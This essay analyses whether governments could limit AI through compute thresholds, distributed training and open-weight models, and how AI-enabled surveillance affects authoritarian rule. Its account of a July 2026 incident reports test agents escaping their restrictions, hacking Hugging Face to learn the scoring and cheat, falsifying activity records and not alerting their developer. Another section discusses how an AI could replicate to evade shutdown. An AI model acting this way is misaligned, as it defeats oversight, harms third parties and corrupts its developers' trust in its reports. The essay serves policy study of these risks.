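The estimates differ partly because Scher's includes the gains from reinforcement learning and distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities and took 3 percent of the compute. But a developer can only distill a model that already exists. If nobody has yet built a dangerous model, the compute needed to build the first one probably falls more slowly than Scher's estimate. After somebody builds one, the compute needed to copy it can fall at the faster rate.

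The data are also poor, because developers rarely publish how much compute they used and researchers therefore have few models to compare. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair implies that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls more than 200-million-fold a year, which is absurd. A better comparison is between two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one outperformed the older with about a tenth of the compute, equivalent to a 40-fold fall in a year. A critic who considered Scher's method unreliable still expected the compute needed for one level of performance to fall about 13-fold over the following year.

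The rate may also be lower for small training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. If other important methods behave the same way, a violator limited to 10^24 FLOP would gain less from them than a company using 10^27 FLOP, and all the times in the table would be too short.

### What could a ban on research achieve?

Barnett thinks governments would have to restrict some AI research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Nobody knows how much this would slow the fall in training costs, but a ban would probably miss much of what drives it. Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Companies filter text more carefully, have models write practice material and pay specialists to produce examples. One supplier of such data, Surge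 AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Much of this work also improves ordinary products, so inspectors would struggle to decide which parts to forbid.

If data accounted for half of the progress on a logarithmic scale, a ban that stopped all other progress would slow the yearly fall from tenfold to about 3.2-fold. The dangerous model in the example would then come within the treaty's limit after six years instead of three.

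A ban would also be expensive. Scher quotes an estimate that better methods make AI about three times cheaper to run every year. If a ban stopped those improvements entirely, after three years customers would pay 27 times as much for the same performance as they would without the ban. The real cost would be lower, because research on particular applications could continue.

Enforcement would intrude on researchers who had done nothing wrong. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 research lists more than 20 possible enforcement methods, including international search warrants, reviews of training code and spying. Software could review the code first and show people only the suspicious parts. But researchers could avoid most of these measures by moving to countries that refuse to cooperate.

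For a short restriction, governments might rely on hardware instead. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests measures such as tight limits on the hidden data that can leave a server, which would probably make training with current methods impossible. The author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a way around these measures, but wouldn't rely on that estimate if AI is rapidly speeding up research by then.

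### Training across scattered sites

Developers normally train a model in one place because the chips exchange huge amounts of data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two ways to spread training across several sites. A large company can link several of its own data centers, or volunteers can pool their chips over the internet.

Spreading a training run across large data centers does little to hide it from governments. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, each of which would use nearly as much power as a nuclear reactor produces.

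Training over the internet is a more serious challenge to enforcement, and it has improved quickly. With the usual method, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years to train over ordinary home connections, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). In newer methods, each site trains its own copy for up to 500 steps before sharing a compressed summary of the changes. The copies diverge between updates, which wastes some of the work. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the compute.

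In March 2026, Clark described the largest such training run so far, Covenant-72B (*ImportAI 449*). About 20 participants, each with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion pieces of text. That takes roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of MIRI's limit. Clark thought the model would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024. Each participant had about 18 H100-equivalents, so MIRI's treaty would have required them all to register.

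At the end of 2025, the largest training runs distributed over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional runs. Their compute had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for conventional runs at the frontier. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in five or six years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because volunteers would have to assemble a huge number of chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, had enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is 20 times MIRI's limit but a fiftieth of Aguirre's.

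Public volunteer projects are easy to find, and a secret network would be much harder to organise. If a violator had a year, kept 16 H100-equivalents at each site and lost efficiency at the rate described above, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 39,000 sites, while one of 10^25 FLOP would need about 130. In MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), Robi Rahman proposes limiting the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed. In his simulations, this would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites. He thinks such a network would be highly unlikely to stay secret, because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites. That argument is convincing for the largest training runs but much less so for a network of 130 sites.

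### Models that anyone can copy

A government can't withdraw a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. If a company shares the weights with only a few partners, the government might stop the weights from spreading, but Barnett doubts that anyone could verify this.

Open-weight models have often caught up with closed models within a year, so a government that waits until a closed model proves dangerous may have only months to prevent the release of an open equivalent. It could ban the publication of such models, and the ban would only need to reach the few developers able to train them, but it would have to cover China as well as the United States.

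Fogelson and colleagues distinguish between abilities with and without a ceiling, and the spread of cheap models matters more for those with one. Where there is a ceiling, cheap models catch up, and a government would have to control a very large number of users or the chips themselves. Computer security may have no ceiling, since attackers and defenders keep trying to outdo each other, so the companies that spend the most could keep a useful lead.

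### The rising price of switching AI off

Restrictions also become harder to impose as companies, armed forces and ordinary people come to rely on AI. Barnett expects restraint to cause larger visible losses as this dependence grows. Investors who have paid for new data centers would lose money if progress stopped. AI companies can lobby against limits, and Barnett cites a Public Citizen count in which one in four US federal lobbyists worked on AI.

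He gives reasons to expect dependence but does not measure it. Interruptions to widely used software can be expensive. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion. Companies that let AI agents run their operations would be similarly exposed to interruptions, and they may no longer have staff who could take over the work.

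When the US government's order took Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June 2026, customers could switch to other models. Switching off all frontier models at once would do far more damage. MIRI's treaty would avoid much of that damage by letting people keep using existing models that aren't themselves dangerous.

Armed forces would be especially reluctant to give up AI while their rivals kept it. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together these came to less than 0.1% of annual defense spending, so American forces could probably still have managed without the companies' AI. That will change if commanders redesign weapons and planning around AI. Foreign inspectors would also find military data centers the hardest to enter.

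### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

The best-documented case of AI systems acting outside their developer's control began as a test of hacking skills. OpenAI meant to keep the agents offline and unable to communicate with one another, but they got around both restrictions and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its security team noticed unusual activity on July 19, about a week after the break-in, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

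OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They apparently carried out the attack to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could cheat to get a pass. The agents also falsified small parts of their activity records in about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators checked.

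The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that hacking real companies was outside the assignment, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). A handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the unauthorised messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how important the messages were.

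METR's investigation focused on only about a week of activity, and the investigators had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it marked any important removals. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had documented dozens of other cases, across all the major AI companies, of agents defying their developers' or users' intentions.

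### Could an AI system keep running against a government's will?

The July incident shows that agents can escape a test, cooperate without instructions and go unnoticed for days. To keep running after a government tried to stop it, a system would have to do much more: copy its own weights to other computers, obtain chips to run on, and make new copies faster than the authorities could find the old ones. Researchers call this autonomous replication and adaptation. In July, OpenAI was able to stop the test runs and quarantine the weights of the model mainly responsible.

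Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could turn much of the internet into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Such a botnet could do enormous damage, but most of its computers could not run a frontier model. Just holding a terabyte of model weights in memory takes about eight of the newest AI chips. A runaway system would therefore have to rent or hijack AI servers, most of which belong to a few large companies that can cut the power.

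Some copies might survive anyway, particularly copies of smaller models or copies that people deliberately hosted. The Conficker worm began spreading in 2008 and was still infecting computers more than ten years later, although it could not adapt as an AI system might. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. He warns that even these might fail, because some data centers have shielding. A government that used them would also do immense harm to its own population.

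Nobody has publicly demonstrated an AI system that could survive a determined government effort to shut it down. But developers may not get many more harmless warnings before a system can do this. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, calls the July attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

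### Will the most capable AI stay easy to find?

Frontier AI may well keep needing huge, visible clusters. When methods improve, companies use the savings to build better models, and they keep buying more chips. Epoch AI's Anson Ho thinks a shortage of compute would probably limit progress even if AI systems did all the research. He puts the chance of 100,000-fold software progress in a single year at only about 15 percent.

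Running many copies of a model after training also takes large numbers of chips. A hidden site with 10,000 of the newest chips could hold only about 1,250 copies of a one-terabyte model, far fewer than a leading company can run. This would limit how much research or hacking a secret project could do, even if it had stolen the world's best model.

Governments could therefore probably control the frontier for longer than they could keep any particular capability out of reach. Controlling the frontier matters more if only an AI far beyond today's models could escape human control, because building one may require clusters that stay too large to hide for many years. But the compute needed to build a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen will keep falling, however far ahead the frontier moves. Defenders with better models could repair software before attackers used cheaper models to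 find its flaws, but they would need much longer to protect a population from a new disease.

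## Would AI surveillance make resistance or evasion impossible?

If home computers could train dangerous models, a government could enforce a limit on AI only by watching a very large number of people. AI is making this surveillance much cheaper. Some therefore expect that a state with good enough AI could find everyone who resisted or evaded it, whether the state wanted to restrict AI or to build it against the public's wishes.

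Governments used to need many loyal people to watch everyone else. The argument is that AI can do most of the watching and sorting at little cost, so a government could find every dissenter before they organised, and no later unrest could change its course.

The argument is largely right about cost. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and 180,000 informers, together one for every 60 inhabitants. A government that wanted to read 1,000 words a day from each of a million people would need about 8,300 human readers, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours. A small language model could read the same billion words for about $130, at prices several companies charged in 2025. Reading that much from everyone in China would cost about $70 million a year and take fewer than 1,000 H100s, so a limit on frontier training would not prevent it. Collecting the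 text and analysing video would cost more. It is much less clear that cheap reading would let a government find every dissenter, or that finding them would keep it in power.

### Lasting totalitarianism and the vulnerable world

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan discusses governments that use terror and total control to remake their people. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or lucky.

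Caplan thinks succession is the weak point of totalitarian states, according to extracts from his essay in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*. A totalitarian state with free neighbours has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn weakens their faith in the system. A totalitarian world government would have no free neighbours to learn from or fall behind. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by 80,000 Hours, summarises the essay as saying that better surveillance, control over people's behaviour and longer-lived leaders would also help a totalitarian state survive. In a 2008 post for Econlib, Caplan guessed there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last a thousand more.

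North Korea suggests that totalitarian rule can last a long time even without AI or a world government. One family has ruled it since 1948, next to a free South Korea. But it has fallen far behind the South economically, as Caplan would expect, and has depended on China's support.

Nick Bostrom, by contrast, considered surveillance as a possible remedy for dangerous technology. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually discover something that makes the destruction of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. He imagines a weapon as destructive as a nuclear bomb that anyone could make at home. If one person in a million wanted to use it, governments would have to stop practically all of about 8,000 people worldwide.

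Bostrom illustrates what this might take by describing a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what each wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a human officer. At his example price of $140 per person a year, the system would now cost about $1.1 trillion a year, slightly more than the world's capital spending on AI.

Bostrom does not conclude that such a system would be good overall. When a reader objected to the wording of a critique, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, its author accepted this point. Bostrom also warns that the system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Caplan considers totalitarianism the greater threat and thinks that turning to world government to prevent catastrophes could bring it about.

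*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* questions the premises of Bostrom's case for surveillance, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technology need not keep advancing in every direction. If governments can keep a dangerous technology from being developed, they don't have to watch everyone who might misuse it. Bostrom himself thinks it can make sense to hold back particularly dangerous technologies, though he considers a general halt to invention hopeless.

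### What face recognition did to protest in China

The best evidence on whether AI suppresses unrest comes from *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database compiled from news reports, and searched about three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 companies that make face-recognition software. One police contract in Heilongjiang province required a system covering at least 30 million people.

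Local police bought more of this AI in the quarter after unrest. A simple comparison between places with more and less AI would therefore be misleading, because the places with the most AI often had the most unrest to begin with. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this. They identified conditions, such as the absence or presence of thunder on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, that predicted whether unrest would break out locally. Then they checked whether the same conditions led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI:

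unrest = a × favourable weather + b × (favourable weather × AI stock) + other factors

They measured everything in standard deviations, which show how much places and times typically differ. They found a = 0.92 and b = −0.23, so an AI stock one standard deviation above average cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by a quarter. When they counted AI and high-resolution cameras together, the effect fell by more than half. Cameras alone had no clear effect, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies. The result for hospitals, schools and other public bodies makes it less likely that the pattern arose only because well-run local governments had both more AI and less unrest.

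The size of the effect is uncertain, as the margin of error around the main estimate runs from almost nothing to about a half. Even if the relation stayed linear, a place would need an AI stock four standard deviations above average to cancel the effect of the weather. The news database also misses unreported unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

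They also found that companies that won police contracts after local unrest had produced about 49 percent more software two years later, including products for ordinary businesses. A government that uses AI to stay in power therefore has an extra reason to fund it.

Protest remained possible after the study ended. In late November 2022, crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities demonstrated against Covid lockdowns, and some called for Xi Jinping to resign. The police traced many participants afterwards, partly through their phones. But within two weeks the government had abandoned most of the restrictions. The virus was already spreading and the lockdowns were damaging the economy, so the protests may only have brought the decision forward.

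### Language models as readers and censors

Language models can search for protesters through what they write, before face recognition could identify them in the street. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) collects several examples. Russia's Oculus system searches online text for banned material and tracks who shares it, and Iranian agencies have used software to estimate the public's mood. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to China. Their users had asked ChatGPT to help debug a tool for finding human rights protests on social media and to write sales pitches for it.

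OpenAI could ban these users because they used its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no company would have seen them. None of these cases shows how much dissent the systems prevented.

A government can also change what the models tell people. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, warns that a model built under Chinese censorship can spread that censorship to users in other countries. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that techniques for making models behave well also help governments control what the models say. It cites China's AI laws and the Trump administration's pressure on American companies to remove diversity instructions from their models.

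Censorship in an open-weight model is easier to undo than censorship in a newspaper, because users can retrain the model. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about topics censored in China. A government can still block such versions within its borders, and most people use whatever model their phone offers.

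Surveillance can silence people even when it works badly, because someone who thinks the police read every message may not send one calling for a protest. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) links surveillance to self-censorship and reduced political activity, and notes that governments of all kinds adopt surveillance systems.

### Ten thousand false suspects

Suppose a government screens a million people for 100 protest organisers. Its software flags 99 percent of the organisers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else:

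real suspects = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false suspects = 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one suspect in a hundred is an organiser. A second, equally accurate test would leave about 100 false suspects and 98 real ones if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. But the errors would often be related, because both tests will flag a person who has the same friends and habits as an organiser. Screening more people also produces more false suspects. Hussain describes SKYNET, an American programme that used the phone records of 55 million people to look for links to terrorism. Wrongly flagging even one person in a thousand would have produced 55,000 false suspects.

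False alarms are a serious obstacle for a government that has to convince a court, but one willing to punish innocent people can detain all 10,000. In China's Xinjiang region, a police data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform flagged 24,412 people in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and arrested another 706, according to government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. Bostrom thinks even free societies might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, almost exactly the ratio in the example, if terrorists had destroyed several cities.

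No screening system can find people who have not yet decided to rebel. The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Now Out of Never* (1991) that the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone because people hid their real opinions until they saw others protest. A government could arrest all the known organisers and still face a crowd of people with no record of dissent. AI might help the government notice the crowd forming sooner, but the government would then need someone to stop it.

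### Would soldiers and officials still matter?

The Stasi knew a lot about East Germany's opposition, but on October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the security forces did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how security forces can restrain a government by refusing its orders, or by overthrowing it or standing aside while others do. Both checks weaken if machines do the work of police and soldiers. *AI-enabled coups* makes the same point about civil servants, whom even dictators now need. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a hypothetical dictator with an army and police force of drones and robots that put down every uprising.

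Replacing the people who enforce orders with machines would do more to make a government impossible to remove than surveillance would. But no government had such a machine force by December 2026. Drones can kill from a distance, while arresting thousands of people, guarding prisons and running a city still require many people to cooperate. An early sign of change is that, in the Chinese data, police departments that had bought AI hired fewer officers the following year and gave more of the new ones desk jobs. That leaves fewer officers on the street who could refuse an order.

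Rivals could also fight over who commands the robots. Lavrentiy Beria ran the Soviet security police and had files on his colleagues, but they arrested him in 1953 with the army's help. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) applies research on coups to AI and notes that rulers both need and fear the forces that protect them. AI makes the state stronger but leaves the ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that supply them. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, insiders, foreign hackers or the builders of an automated army could take control of it, which might make coups more likely. A divided elite therefore makes a regime less secure but doesn't necessarily help the public, because the winner might be just as oppressive.

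*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because a ruler can't threaten a machine or count on its patriotism, and because AI may leave many citizens unemployed and angry. The first reason applies to agents that act on their own, like those that escaped OpenAI's test in July 2026, but hardly to face recognition, which doesn't depend on loyalty. Unemployed people might have more reason to rebel, but they would lose one of their best means of resistance because they could no longer strike.

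### Outside powers, encryption and citizens with AI

Surveillance at home does not protect a government from a foreign army. The Allies ended Hitler's rule, and Vietnam's invasion drove Cambodia's Khmer Rouge from power in 1979. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* lists war, internal resistance and succession as the usual causes of a totalitarian regime's fall. Foreign governments can also shelter exiles and hack the surveillance system. They can refuse to sell the regime chips, but text surveillance needs too few for that to matter much. All of this requires rival powers, which is why Caplan worries so much about world government.

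End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it. This makes it far harder to read everyone's messages in transit, but the police may still learn who contacted whom and when. They can also search a phone, infect it with spyware or recruit someone in the group. A government can block encrypted apps altogether, and in 2024 Apple removed WhatsApp and Signal from its Chinese app store on the government's orders. Encryption therefore protects a small, careful group better than a mass movement, which has to let strangers join.

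Citizens can use AI too. An open-weight model on a private computer can translate foreign news, look for spyware or rewrite a text so that its style doesn't reveal the author. But the government can combine phone, bank and camera records from the whole population, while each citizen sees only a tiny part. The police also need only one mistake to catch a dissident. AI in private hands makes total control less likely, but it probably doesn't offset the government's advantage.

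AI surveillance as it was in 2026 did not make resistance or evasion impossible. Surveillance has made organised protest harder and more dangerous, particularly in countries where courts and elections do not restrain the police. In the United States, opponents of data centers work mostly through votes, permits and lawsuits, which do not require secrecy. Surveillance would threaten them mainly if the government began to punish lawful opposition.

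### Would limits on AI need the same surveillance?

The smaller the computer that could train a dangerous model, the more a government has to watch. The table assumes that such a model takes 10^27 FLOP to train today and that a violator is willing to spend five years training it. The last column shows how long better methods would take to reduce the FLOP required to each level, if it falls 3-fold, 10-fold or 60-fold a year.

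| Compute needed | Smallest cluster that could do it | What a government would have to watch | Years from now (3×, 10×, 60×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 16,000 H100-equivalents | About 300 to 1,300 large data centers | 0 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 160 H100-equivalents | 10,000–30,000 data centers and millions of businesses | 4.2, 2, 1.1 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | Small server rooms anywhere | 6.3, 3, 1.7 |
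| 10^22 FLOP | One powerful gaming card | Homes | 10.5, 5, 2.8 |

The last row is somewhat too pessimistic, because a gaming card has too little memory to train a large model efficiently. Enforcement at the top of the table is ordinary industrial regulation. Inspectors count chips and read power meters at large companies' sites, and most people would never notice.

Checking how people use AI could be more intrusive, depending on the method. Barnett mentions that monitors could either look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or confirm that the chips run only approved models. Looking for forbidden work means that software, and sometimes a person, examines what users ask. Confirming which model is running doesn't require anyone to read conversations, so it would protect privacy much better as long as the approved models were safe.

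Monitoring the leading companies' roughly 5,000 technical staff could postpone the need to monitor everyone else. It would be a heavy burden on those staff, but they are only about one in 1.6 million people worldwide. If a ban on research slowed the fall in training costs from 10-fold to 3.2-fold a year, home computers would become a concern after ten years instead of five. Once AI did most of the research, governments would also have to monitor the people using the models.

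Enforcement would intrude much more on privacy somewhere between 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP, when it moved from recognisable data centers to ordinary offices. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for patterns of data transfer that indicate training spread over many sites. They could do this without reading anyone's messages, but they would have to analyse the traffic of millions of innocent customers, and a large backup might look suspicious.

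Monitoring home computers would produce an overwhelming number of false alarms. If software inspected 100 million computers and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the police would have 100,000 homes to search. Few democracies would tolerate searches on that scale for long without a disaster to justify them.

Governments could avoid some of this by controlling chip sales. Barnett recommends restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and offering them remote access to large data centers instead. Inspectors would then have fewer places to visit, but cloud companies would keep records of their customers' work, which a government could demand. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the risk is greater without it, since unrestricted AI could serve a police state. That is plausible while enforcement is limited to data centers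 and a few thousand specialists, but it would be hard to defend if the treaty came to require surveillance of homes.

Even total surveillance at home would not reveal what a government's rivals were building. It could also help the government hide its own AI project. If constant monitoring frightened a project's 200 insiders enough to cut each one's yearly chance of informing from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the chance of exposure within a year would fall from 87 to 18 percent.
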